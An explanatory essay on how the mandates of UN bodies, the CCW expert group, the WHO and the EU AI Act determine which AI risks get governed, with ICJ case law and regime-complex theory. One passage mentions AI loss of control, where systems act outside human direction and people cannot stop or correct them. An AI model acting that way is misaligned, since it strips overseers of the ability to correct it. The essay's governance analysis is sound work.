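# How Institutional Mandates Decide Which AI Risks Are Governed

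## What is a mandate, and how can it keep a risk from being governed?

Every public body that makes rules on artificial intelligence (AI) works under a mandate, a text that sets which matters the body may take up, for how long, and what kind of result it may produce. The UN Security Council and the European Union have mandates, as do the small expert groups that diplomats set up for a few years to study a single type of weapon. States wrote many of these texts decades before AI became a concern, and the drafters of some recent ones deliberately left out part of the subject. A well-known AI risk can therefore go ungoverned even when most governments want rules on it, because no body has the authority to write them. It is harder to tell whether the mandates are the real cause, because the governments that cite a mandate's limits are often the ones that set them.

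The most durable mandates are in founding treaties. The General Assembly and the Security Council work under the UN Charter of 1945, and the World Health Organization (WHO) under a constitution that states adopted in 1946. An existing body can also create a new one by resolution and give it a task, as the General Assembly did in August 2025 when it set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The EU can pass binding laws, but only in fields that its member states have assigned to it by treaty, which lawyers call legislative competences. In any of these texts, or in a law made under them, the scope clause sets out what the text covers, and an exclusion removes some activity from that coverage.

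One mandate in military AI illustrates how much can depend on a single sentence. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, renewed the work of a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The group's task for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and the parties left open whether that instrument would be binding. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe how the word "lethal" alone divided the group. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it in the working description of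 these weapons, pointing out that it appears in the group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to remove it, partly because they feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing.

The words "by consensus" matter at least as much, because under a consensus rule any formal objection stops a decision. Autonomous weapons show the effect, since two forums handle them under different rules. In December 2025 the General Assembly, which votes, adopted a resolution on these weapons by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, despite opposition from Russia and the United States. In November 2026 the CCW parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous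 weapons* (2026), but opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States, was enough to prevent negotiations. The Assembly's easier rule produces weaker results, however, because its resolutions are recommendations, whereas a CCW protocol binds the states that join it.

### Powers given and powers implied

The legal account of what a mandate does comes largely from the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague. A state has general competence and needs nobody's permission to take up a subject, but an international organisation has authority only within the powers its members give it to serve the purpose they created it for. Lawyers call this limit the principle of speciality.

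Founders cannot foresee everything, though, and a strict reading of a mandate would leave an organisation unable to respond to events they had not imagined. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion, which is a legal answer the Court gives to a UN body and not a judgment between two states. Attackers had killed several UN agents on duty, among them Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury.

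The Charter has no provision on this, so the judges reasoned from the work the UN has to do. The UN sends people on dangerous missions, and they cannot act independently if they must rely on their own governments for protection. Nor could the UN function if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together on each claim. The Court concluded that the power to bring claims was essential to the UN's duties, and held that the organisation had it "by necessary implication". Such powers are called implied powers.

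Judge Green Hackworth disagreed with the majority about claims on behalf of the victims themselves. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, he argued that the UN was an organisation of "delegated and enumerated powers", and that an implied power had to flow from one the members had expressly granted. The majority's view became the accepted law, but the word "necessary" still leaves room for both readings. Governments will rely on the majority's reasoning when they want an AI body to do more, and on Hackworth's when they want it to do less.

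### The question the WHO could not ask

The limits of implied powers became clear in 1996, when the International Court of Justice responded to two requests for its opinion on nuclear weapons. In 1993 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked a very similar question, whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "in any circumstance permitted under international law". On 8 July 1996 the Court voted eleven to three not to answer the WHO, in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), and thirteen to one to answer the General Assembly.

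The WHO is a specialised agency, an organisation with its own treaty and members that is linked to the UN by agreement. The Court can answer such an agency only if the UN has authorised the agency to ask for opinions, the question is a legal one, and it arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO met the first condition through its 1948 agreement with the UN. It also met the second. Some states had objected that the question was essentially political, but the judges replied that a question can have political aspects and still call for a legal assessment.

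The request failed on the third condition. Article 2 of the WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the Court accepted that these allow the organisation to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and to prepare for them. But the WHO had asked whether using the weapons would be lawful, and neither the health effects nor the measures a health body must take depend on the answer.

The WHO's supporters had a stronger argument than this suggests. The World Health Assembly had recorded that no health service in the world could cope meaningfully with even one nuclear explosion. Prevention was therefore the only remedy, and the Assembly believed it required clarity about the law. Anyone who wants a body with authority over a harm to address its cause will reason the same way. The judges answered that the WHO may take only preventive measures within its listed functions. They also noted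 that the WHO's own experts had written in 1987 that it was not for them to outline the political steps for removing the threat of nuclear war.

The WHO also could not claim an implied power, as the UN had done in 1949. This was partly because of the WHO's own purposes and partly because of the design of the UN system, which gives the UN general powers and each agency a sector. Questions about the use of force, armaments and disarmament belong to the UN. The Court reasoned that the idea of a specialised agency would lose nearly all its meaning if an agency could claim power to deal with a weapon just by showing that the weapon could affect its objectives.

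The Court also rejected two fallback arguments. The first was that the World Health Assembly had adopted its request by the required majority, but the Court replied that a correct vote cannot validate a decision that is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the body's powers. The second was that the General Assembly had passed a resolution welcoming the WHO's request, which the judges took as political support that could not widen the limits in the Charter.

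The General Assembly met none of these obstacles. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) explains that the Charter allows the Assembly to ask for an opinion on "any legal question". Some states argued that the Assembly, too, could ask only about matters within its own field. The Court saw no need to settle the point, because the Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, which expressly mentions disarmament and the regulation of armaments. The Court therefore answered the question. According to its *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but they could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

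The WHO case is strong evidence that a mandate can stop a body from taking up a matter, but much weaker evidence that a mandate can leave a risk ungoverned, because a second body with a wider mandate asked nearly the same question and got an answer. Courts also rarely decide where a mandate ends. The Court itself repeated that each UN organ must first determine its own jurisdiction, so in most meetings the members, who have interests in the result, argue out the limits among themselves. Speciality restrains only organisations, so states can write a new mandate or negotiate elsewhere without one, as they did outside the UN for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

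### Four steps of governance, and four ways to miss a risk

A body that may take up a risk may still be unable to do much about it, so it helps to divide governance into four steps: states discuss the risk, a body recommends what to do, rules bind states or companies, and someone checks that they comply, as international inspectors do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 24 November 2026 the Security Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, argued there that no weapon or technology should take the conduct of war beyond human control. That debate is an example of the first step, and the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons is an example of the second. A forum gap exists where no existing body can take the next step on a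 risk. Bruun and colleagues found that many of the 2025 talks on AI and security were still at the stage of agreeing on terms and listing concerns.

The simplest way a mandate can keep a risk from being governed is to exclude it explicitly. When the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, it limited both to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 members therefore have no mandate to assess software that picks targets in war, even if they think it is dangerous. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. These exclusions require no interpretation, and only a change to the text would remove them.

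Other risks fall between two bodies. Suppose a police drone selects a person and fires without an officer's decision. The GGE works mainly with international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, but most policing takes place outside armed conflict. The Global Dialogue covers non-military AI, so it could in principle discuss the drone, but states set it up to share good practice and discuss cooperation, not to regulate weapons. In May 2025 the General Assembly held two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with 96 states present. Many welcomed the chance to raise law enforcement and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, which suggests that they had too little opportunity to discuss either at the GGE in Geneva.

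A third kind of failure occurs when a subject is clearly within a body's mandate but the body cannot reach a decision on it. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" at the CCW conference of November 2026. On the last night, "elaborate" replaced it, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was dropped. The GGE now has until the end of 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and only then will states decide whether it is to be binding. Løvold severely criticizes the outcome, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. More than ten years of talks have not yet led to negotiations on binding rules.

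The fourth way is harder to spot because the body has all the power it needs on paper, but the risk fits poorly with the conditions for using it. The Security Council can impose binding measures, including sanctions and force, once it determines under Article 39 of the Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that states designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct. Harm involving AI often runs through private companies, systems that outsiders cannot inspect, and digital infrastructure that hides who did what. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them, fits Article 39 even less well. There may be no aggressor to name, and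 by the time Council members agree that peace is under threat, it may be too late to act effectively. Article 39 is loosely worded and the Council could stretch it, but the Center says the implications of AI for such findings remain underdeveloped.

These failures need different repairs. A new scope clause would not help a body that already covers the subject but is deadlocked, and majority voting in the CCW would not by itself bring police drones within its remit. Some risks face two of these failures at once. The text of the UN civilian bodies' mandates excludes targeting software that only advises a human officer, and the software also falls outside the GGE's subject because the officer still decides whether to attack.

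The table below lists the main forums as of December 2026. Its last column gives the furthest step each mandate allows, which for some forums is well beyond what they have done on AI. The GGE, for example, got as far as a final report. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair said the group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

| Forum | Source of mandate | Matters covered | Decision rule | Highest step it can reach |
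|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, with its First Committee for disarmament | UN Charter | Any matter within the Charter, including weapons and military AI | Vote | Recommendation; it can also convene treaty negotiations |
| Security Council | UN Charter | Threats to international peace and security | Nine of 15 votes and no veto by a permanent member | Binding measures and checks on compliance; on AI so far, mainly debates |
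| CCW and its GGE | 1980 treaty; GGE mandate for 2027–28 from the November 2026 conference | Lethal autonomous weapons | Consensus | Binding rules for states that join a protocol; the GGE itself only recommends |
| Informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva | Assembly resolution 80/58 (2025) | AI in the military domain | None; states share views | Discussion |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) | Non-military AI only | Neither makes rules | Discussion, with the panel's reports as evidence |
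| European Union | EU treaties; AI Act (2024) | AI on the EU market, except for purely military, defence or national security purposes | Qualified majority of governments plus a majority in the European Parliament | Binding rules and checks on compliance |

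## What does research on overlapping institutions predict?

The forums that now handle AI were set up by states at different times and for different purposes, and few of them can overrule another. The General Assembly can direct the scientific panel it created, but it cannot tell the parties to the CCW what to negotiate, and neither body has any say over the EU's AI Act. Political scientists have studied overlapping institutions for more than twenty years, in fields from trade to refugee protection. They disagree about who gains from the overlap and how much the institutions themselves affect the outcome, and these disagreements lead to predictions that can be tested against the AI cases.

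### Who owns a seed

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules and institutions through which states cooperate on a subject. Most early research examined regimes one at a time, as if states negotiated each with no earlier rules in place. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor argued that states no longer make rules this way. They introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with one subject and have no agreed ranking.

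Raustiala and Victor studied the ownership of plant genes. For most of history nobody owned these genes, and anyone could take a few seeds and breed from them. By the 1990s governments treated wild plants as national property and increasingly allowed firms to patent improved varieties. The rules came from a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of crop research centres with gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), and the Convention on Biological Diversity. The two traced how these institutions affected one another over several decades.

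Raustiala and Victor expected older rules to constrain newer ones, which social scientists call path dependence, and they found this in the details of the rules on plants. When negotiators of the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property turned to plants in the late 1980s, breeders' rights were already in law, and many developing countries had already declared their opposition to them. Because no single approach could win agreement, the negotiators required countries to protect plant varieties either by patents or by some "effective" system of their own, and put off a review for four years. By contrast, the diplomats who wrote the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had no earlier rules to work around, and they agreed on precise limits with firm dates.

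Raustiala and Victor also expected states to go forum shopping, choosing the existing forum most likely to give the result they want. In 1983, developing countries used their majority at the FAO to have all plant genetic resources declared the common heritage of mankind. The United States, with some European support, took intellectual property to the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents.

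The biodiversity convention and TRIPS offer the most direct comparison for mandates. They had broadly the same member states, yet the convention's rules on intellectual property partly undercut those in TRIPS. Environment ministries negotiated the convention with campaign groups present, while trade ministries negotiated TRIPS largely in private. A forum's subject can therefore change what a government asks for, because it determines which ministry attends. For military AI, the equivalent would be a defence ministry attending one meeting and a digital ministry another, each with its own instructions.

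Conflicts rarely lasted inside a single institution but persisted at the boundaries between institutions, which Raustiala and Victor call "joints." Negotiators tried to contain these conflicts with savings clauses, which are meant to leave another treaty's rules untouched. An exclusion of military AI also leaves a subject to other institutions, but unlike a savings clause, which protects existing rules, it can leave that subject with no rules.

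Raustiala and Victor also noticed that specialised and general forums fail differently. The FAO's plant talks moved quickly when the main parties agreed and largely stalled in the 1990s, when they disagreed. Broad negotiations with a public deadline usually produced a text, but one vague enough to cover the disagreement. If that holds for AI, a specialised group like the GGE should stall while the major powers are divided, and summits and general resolutions should keep producing broad language. However, the evidence comes from the history of a single issue, and Raustiala and Victor offered their expectations as conjectures to explore, not as a full theory.

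### Choosing a forum and changing the rules

Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) introduced a set of short studies on trade, human rights, patents, European defence, refugees and election monitoring. They asked each contributor to consider what would probably have happened without the overlapping institutions. The question is hard to answer for a historical case, and the answers are judgements, but it is the right question for finding out whether institutions have any effect.

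Alter and Meunier distinguished three strategies that people often confuse. In forum shopping, a government seeks one favourable decision on a specific problem. Judith Kelley found in her study of election monitoring that governments did this by choosing the observers most likely to approve their elections. Regime shifting is more ambitious because the government moves a matter to another forum to change the wider rules on it. Strategic inconsistency means writing a contradictory rule in a parallel forum so that states can choose which rule to follow.

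Alexander Betts's refugee study is the closest to the concerns of AI governance. European governments left the 1951 Refugee Convention alone and built separate forums on migration and internal displacement. There they developed measures that stopped many would-be refugees from reaching European territory, where the convention's duties would have applied. The UN refugee agency's mandate stayed nearly the same on paper while the important decisions moved elsewhere. A mandate's text is therefore a poor guide to its influence unless one also looks at what states do outside it.

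Across the studies, overlap sometimes benefited powerful states and sometimes weaker ones. Alter and Meunier identified disagreement among states as a condition for overlap to matter at all. States that broadly agree coordinate and clear up any confusion between their institutions. When states disagree, some block attempts at clarification, and each then follows the interpretation it prefers. This complicates any claim that a gap in AI rules comes from poor institutional design, since states would probably soon fix a badly drawn boundary if they all wanted to.

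A state may also choose a forum with later disputes in mind. If it has a trade complaint, it may be able to file under a regional agreement, file at the World Trade Organization, or not file at all. Busch (2007) argues in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* that some complainants want a precedent that affects only some of their trading partners, some want one that affects them all, and others would rather have no precedent. Similarly, a government might resist a modest rule on one kind of military AI because it expects the rule to set a wider precedent.

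Robert Keohane and David Victor gave a more hopeful account in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They looked at the UN climate treaties, clubs of large emitters, development funds and the ozone agreements, and argued that a loose set of institutions can adapt and experiment in ways a single treaty cannot. Action can also go ahead in one institution when it is stuck in another. That advantage depends on at least one institution being willing and able to act, which is in doubt for several AI risks.

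In their review *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Raustiala (2018) argued that the essential feature of overlapping institutions is the absence of hierarchy, because no one can settle which rule prevails when two conflict. They said such arrangements keep growing because creating a body is often easier than changing one. In 2002, for example, states set up a separate Global Fund to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria although the WHO already existed. Comprehensive treaties are rare, and even the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea left fish stocks and territorial claims for others to deal with.

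Two of their observations concern mandates directly. Some goals go unmet because they fall in gaps between institutions' mandates. A government can also cite its compliance with one institution's obligations as an excuse for not doing what critics ask under another. From outside, both would look the same, as a risk that no one is governing.

### One dispute, three readings

Patents on medicines have become the test case for the main theories because scholars on three sides have used the same events. TRIPS required countries to protect patents, including those on medicines, while HIV was spreading and treatment was expensive. Developing countries had been outmanoeuvred in the trade talks that produced TRIPS, and they turned to the WHO, the FAO and the biodiversity convention, where they had more influence and where health or farming came first. In 2001, World Trade Organization members adopted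 the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health.

Laurence Helfer reads this as successful regime shifting. Weaker states obtained sympathetic statements and rules in friendlier forums, then took them back to the World Trade Organization, where they could present their demands as an effort to reconcile two bodies of international rules. According to Alter and Meunier, these states did not fundamentally relax TRIPS but secured more flexibility than American and European patent holders may have wanted.

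*Regime Proliferation and World Politics* (Drezner 2007) treats the same episode as a temporary exception. Drezner argues that institutions help weak states because a single clear set of rules gives everyone a common reference point, so others notice when a powerful state breaks the rules. As rules multiply, that reference point becomes less clear. A state can follow the rules it likes, break the others and still claim to comply. Strong states are also best placed to create new forums and enforce their decisions. Drezner concludes that, beyond a certain point, adding institutions makes outcomes depend more on power.

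He chose the Doha Declaration as a hard test because it seemed to contradict his argument. He used "viscosity", the physics term for a fluid's resistance to flowing, to describe how hard it is to move from one forum to another. Links to other trade issues and concern for the institution's reputation made moving harder in 2001, but only for a time. The United States also pursued stricter patent terms in bilateral trade agreements, where its economic power gave it more influence.

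Gehring and Faude, whose work Alter and Raustiala discuss, see order emerging from competition between overlapping institutions. A state that belongs to two such institutions has some interest in keeping them from damaging each other, so when it acts in one, it considers the effect on the other. Over time the institutions adapt and develop a division of labour that nobody designed. Gehring and Faude find this pattern in medicine patents and in trade in genetically modified crops. They expect the most elaborate arrangements where the supporters of rival institutions are about equally strong.

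Much of this disagreement is about timing and what counts as success. Helfer's evidence is strongest on the wording that weaker states won, and Drezner's on what powerful states did next. Gehring and Faude ask whether the institutions settled into stable roles, which can happen even if the result is unfair. An account of AI governance that ends when a resolution is adopted will therefore tend to favour Helfer, while one that follows compliance for ten years may well favour Drezner.

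Overlapping institutions may not divide the work between them. Stephanie Hofmann's contribution to Alter and Meunier's collection found that the EU's defence policy largely copied NATO, although many states belonged to both and would have been better served by institutions with different strengths. Governments can also deliberately reduce conflict between institutions. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a historical study of international civil aviation, examines how states do this by merging institutions, dissolving them or redrawing their mandates.

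### Subjects that never reach the agenda

All these studies begin with a subject that several institutions already deal with, so they are of little help with a risk that no institution has taken up. Older work on power is more useful there. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by who won political decisions. They argued that people also exercise power by confining debate to safe subjects, so that challenges to their interests never come up. Bachrach and Baratz called the result a non-decision.

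Critics objected that nobody can observe an event that did not happen. This objection is easier to answer in diplomacy than in most fields, because negotiations leave drafts. If an early draft covers military AI and the final text does not, someone asked for the change, and the record may show who. If no government ever proposed a subject, there is no such evidence, and governments may have stayed silent because they feared a powerful opponent, lacked interest or overlooked the subject.

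Radoslav Dimitrov and colleagues brought a related problem to international relations in *International Nonregimes* (2007). A non-regime is a policy area in which states have no agreement to coordinate their actions. They pointed out that scholars who study only successful agreements cannot tell which conditions made the difference, because the same conditions may have been present where states failed to agree. Similarly, scholars cannot explain the lack of binding rules on military AI by studying only failures. States accepted a ban on chemical weapons, with inspections, so their reluctance to limit weapons that matter to their security cannot fully explain the lack of rules on military AI.

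Campaigners and expert organisations also filter what governments hear about, so a gap in the rules may form long before any diplomat consults a mandate. Charli Carpenter studied how a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers in human rights and arms control. Smaller groups and sympathetic governments tend to follow when these organisations take up a cause, and without them it can stall however serious the harm. Alter and Meunier cite her finding that a cause can fail because it overlaps with the work of too many organisations, none of which can make it distinctively its own. Autonomous weapons were a marginal concern of a few academics until Human Rights Watch took them up in 2012, and an international campaign began the following year.

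### From general theory to AI

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied this research to AI in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), which asks whether states should create one central institution or leave the work to many. They compared the histories of environmental, trade and security regimes, since AI had little institutional history. A central body would have more political weight and would save governments the expense of following many processes. But it might be slow and brittle, and strict rules might keep important states from joining.

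Cihon, Maas and Kemp argued that a single institution could deter forum shopping, but that forum shopping sometimes helps states get around a deadlock. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and that fragmentation would probably continue for the time being. They recommended monitoring whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or were inadequate.

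Their comparison could not settle that, because it drew on other fields. There is now much more evidence, including the UN bodies of 2025, the AI Act and the CCW conference of November 2026. Bruun and colleagues found that participants in many of the 2025 talks on AI and security were still agreeing on terms. This gives little support to the idea of self-organisation, although young institutions might be at that stage in any case. The drafts, votes and statements are sharper evidence, and the theories predict different things about what they will contain.

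1. If path dependence is at work, scope clauses should pass from older texts into newer ones with little argument, even after the sponsors or the politics have changed. The limit to civilian AI, for example, should arrive ready-made from an earlier resolution. The prediction fails if governments reopen the boundary each time and draw it to suit their current interests.

2. Drezner's argument implies that the leading military powers will prefer whichever forum lets them block a decision, and that their objections will change with the forum. A government that tells the General Assembly to leave autonomous weapons to the CCW should then also resist binding rules at the CCW. Its acceptance of such rules there would count against him, as would a majority elsewhere winning rules that changed how that government behaved.

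3. On Helfer's account, regime shifting has two stages. Dissatisfied states first take a blocked matter to a friendlier forum, and the language they win there later alters the text in the original one. Votes in the General Assembly would show only the first stage. To confirm the second, a CCW draft would have to adopt wording or commitments from the Assembly that its opponents had previously kept out.

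4. If Gehring and Faude are right, a matter that one body excludes should find a place in another, and governments that belong to both should refer to that arrangement when they defend the exclusion. The second body should also be able to go as far as the first, since a forum for discussion is no substitute for one that can make binding rules. The research on non-decisions and gatekeepers suggests the opposite for risks that cross several mandates, such as loss of control over a military system. Drafts should lose the relevant words before any vote, or never contain them, and no major organisation should be campaigning for their return.

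## Why do the UN's AI panel and dialogue leave out military AI?

Member states chose to leave military AI out of the two bodies the General Assembly created in August 2025. The UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss disarmament, so it could have included military AI. No committee's field of work required the limit, because the Assembly adopted the founding resolution, 79/325, in plenary without sending it through any of its specialised committees. The non-military domain clause they used had already appeared in several UN texts with different sponsors, which makes it a good test of the prediction that scope clauses pass from one text to the next with little argument.

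### A definition copied forward

The wording goes back to resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, the Assembly's first on AI in general. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states backed the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). For its own purposes, the resolution limited the term "AI systems" to those in the non-military domain, at every stage from pre-design to decommissioning. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-led text with the same limit, on helping developing countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. China had also co-sponsored the American resolution, as the British newspaper Morning Star noted.

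The drafters gave no reason for the limit in either text, but the two sponsors have the world's most advanced AI industries and largest military budgets, and each had an obvious interest in keeping a general resolution from applying to its armed forces. Other states also gave up little by accepting the limit, since both resolutions were recommendations and neither created a body whose work the limit could restrict.

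That changed with the Global Digital Compact, in which states decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue. They adopted the Compact, a set of commitments on internet access, data and AI, on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The first full draft, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces, stated the goal of a safe and inclusive digital future and followed it with an appeal for international cooperation. In the adopted text, the sentence after the goal limits the Compact's commitments to the non-military domain.

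States addressed military AI elsewhere in the wider package. In the Pact, they promised to keep assessing the risks of military AI and to press ahead with talks on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the General Assembly also adopted a First Committee resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which leaves out civilian AI and reuses the American resolution's list of life-cycle stages. Formally, this is the division of labour that Gehring and Faude would expect.

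### Six months of drafts

Negotiations on the two new bodies began in January 2025, led by Spain and Costa Rica. The early drafts did not exclude military AI. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected the main points from the first consultations, proposed a panel that would look ahead and give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies. The zero draft, or first full draft, followed on 19 March. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced all 23 of its operative paragraphs, which set out its decisions, and commented on some of them. None of those paragraphs restricted either body to civilian AI, and the ICC did not ask for a restriction.

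The limit was in the preamble by the second revision, on 4 June, and each of the next two revisions strengthened it. The table shows it alongside the other main change in the drafts, which concerned the plan for what states would do next on AI governance.

| Version (2025) | Treatment of military AI | Next step on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | No limit | Possible review of the two bodies' structure |
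| Zero draft, 19 March | No limit in the operative paragraphs | Review of both bodies |
| Second revision, 4 June | Describes the Compact as covering the non-military domain | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | The resolution "does not touch" the military development or use of AI | A separate resolution on AI governance before that review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The resolution and the activities of both bodies stay within the non-military domain | A negotiated declaration |
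| Adopted text, 26 August | Same as the fourth revision | Consultations to agree "common understandings" |

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the limit to non-military AI only in describing the Compact, so a reader could have argued that a new resolution was free to go further. The third revision, published on 24 June, applied the limit to the resolution itself but left room for scientists to study matters that the resolution did not mention. The fourth revision, published on 17 July, extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

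The public record does not show which government asked for this. States negotiated in informal consultations, for which the UN keeps no official minutes, and the published drafts do not show who proposed each change. In *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, Digital Watch pointed out the new clarification but named no state behind it. The United Nations' official calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists one consultation between the second and third revisions, on 11 June, and none between the third and the fourth, so the last and most important tightening probably came out of private contacts. The sponsors of the 2024 resolutions may have asked for it, but many other governments had the same motive.

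The drafts don't give the reasons either. The 4 June wording suggests the one that was easiest to defend, that the two bodies should cover civilian AI because the Compact that created them did. This is path dependence much as Raustiala and Victor described it. But copying alone would have ended with the 4 June version. Somebody cared enough about the limit to have it rewritten twice in six weeks, and wording that had defined a term in 2024 now restricted the work of 40 scientists.

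It is uncertain whether other states got something in return for the military limit. The explicit limit appeared in the same draft as several provisions that developing countries had reason to welcome, including open-source AI, help with high-performance computing and a plan for a further resolution on AI governance. This could reflect a bargain, but if so, it was a poor one for whoever wanted the further resolution. That plan was the contentious point, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. It was reduced to a declaration and then to "common understandings", while the military limit reached its strongest form. The provisions on open-source AI and computing survived, but the Panel lost its early-warning role. Its task is now to synthesise existing research in one annual report, with thematic briefs, such as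 one on AI agents, where it thinks them necessary.

### What the Panel may study

The final wording of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain" and adds that their activities "do not refer to" AI for military purposes. The first limit concerns the setting in which people use AI, and the second concerns their purpose. The two usually exclude the same systems. For example, both bar the Panel from assessing a system that guides missiles, and neither bars it from assessing one that screens job applicants.

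The exclusion of military AI is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a company sells the same language model to a hospital and an army. Doctors use it to summarise patient records and suggest diagnoses, while intelligence officers use it to summarise intercepted messages and rank suspected enemy positions. In both places the model sometimes invents a detail that nobody notices.

The Panel can review the research on how often the model invents things, how easily users can get round its safeguards and what its developer tested before release. These findings concern the model itself and would be true even if the army had never bought it. The Panel can also assess the hospital, including whether doctors stop checking summaries once they trust them. It cannot assess whether intelligence officers develop the same habit, although the result could be an attack on the wrong building.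 An army could draw its own conclusions from the findings on doctors, but the Panel could not draw them for it.

A military hospital would be even harder to classify, because its setting is military but diagnosing a soldier's pneumonia is arguably not a military purpose. Since the Assembly joined the two parts with "and", a cautious panel would avoid the case if either applied. "Refer to" is also ambiguous. Read loosely, it means only that the Panel's work is not about military AI, but read strictly, it would rule out even a passing mention of an army's use of the model.

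Even with this limit, the Panel can assess much of the evidence on AI risk, because that evidence concerns what models can do, whoever owns them. Its mandate covers a finding that a model can discover serious flaws in software, as well as criminals' use of that model. The limit excludes the most where the danger comes from the military setting itself, as when officers must accept or reject a recommendation within seconds, or when two rival armies' systems react to each other. The Panel would also struggle to explain why governments are spending so heavily on AI if it had to leave out defence.

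The resolution doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a topic is military, so the Panel must initially judge for itself. Its members have some reason to be cautious, because the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact in 2027. The United Kingdom has urged the members to agree on how they will write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. A rule on dual-use research would fit well among them.

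### The first year

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which Spain's Foreign Ministry presented as a sign of broad support in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). That agreement ended less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, quotes the American representative calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

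She urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions, the first being international peace and security. On its face, that is an argument for the UN to deal with military AI before civilian AI. Yet two months earlier the United States had opposed the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. It was citing the UN's mandate to object to the UN's work on civilian AI while not supporting its work on military AI, which is roughly what one would expect of a leading power under Drezner's argument.

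The Panel's terms run until February 2029. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, whom Secretary-General António Guterres presented alongside its early work in a briefing that the United Nations transcribed. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue (China Daily, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, and its job as recording where researchers agree and disagree.

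The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, and discussed the Panel's findings in four thematic groups. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Egriselda López of El Salvador had called it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. Ressa wondered in the same article whether member states would act. The mandate gives them little to act on, since the Dialogue produces only a co-chairs' summary.

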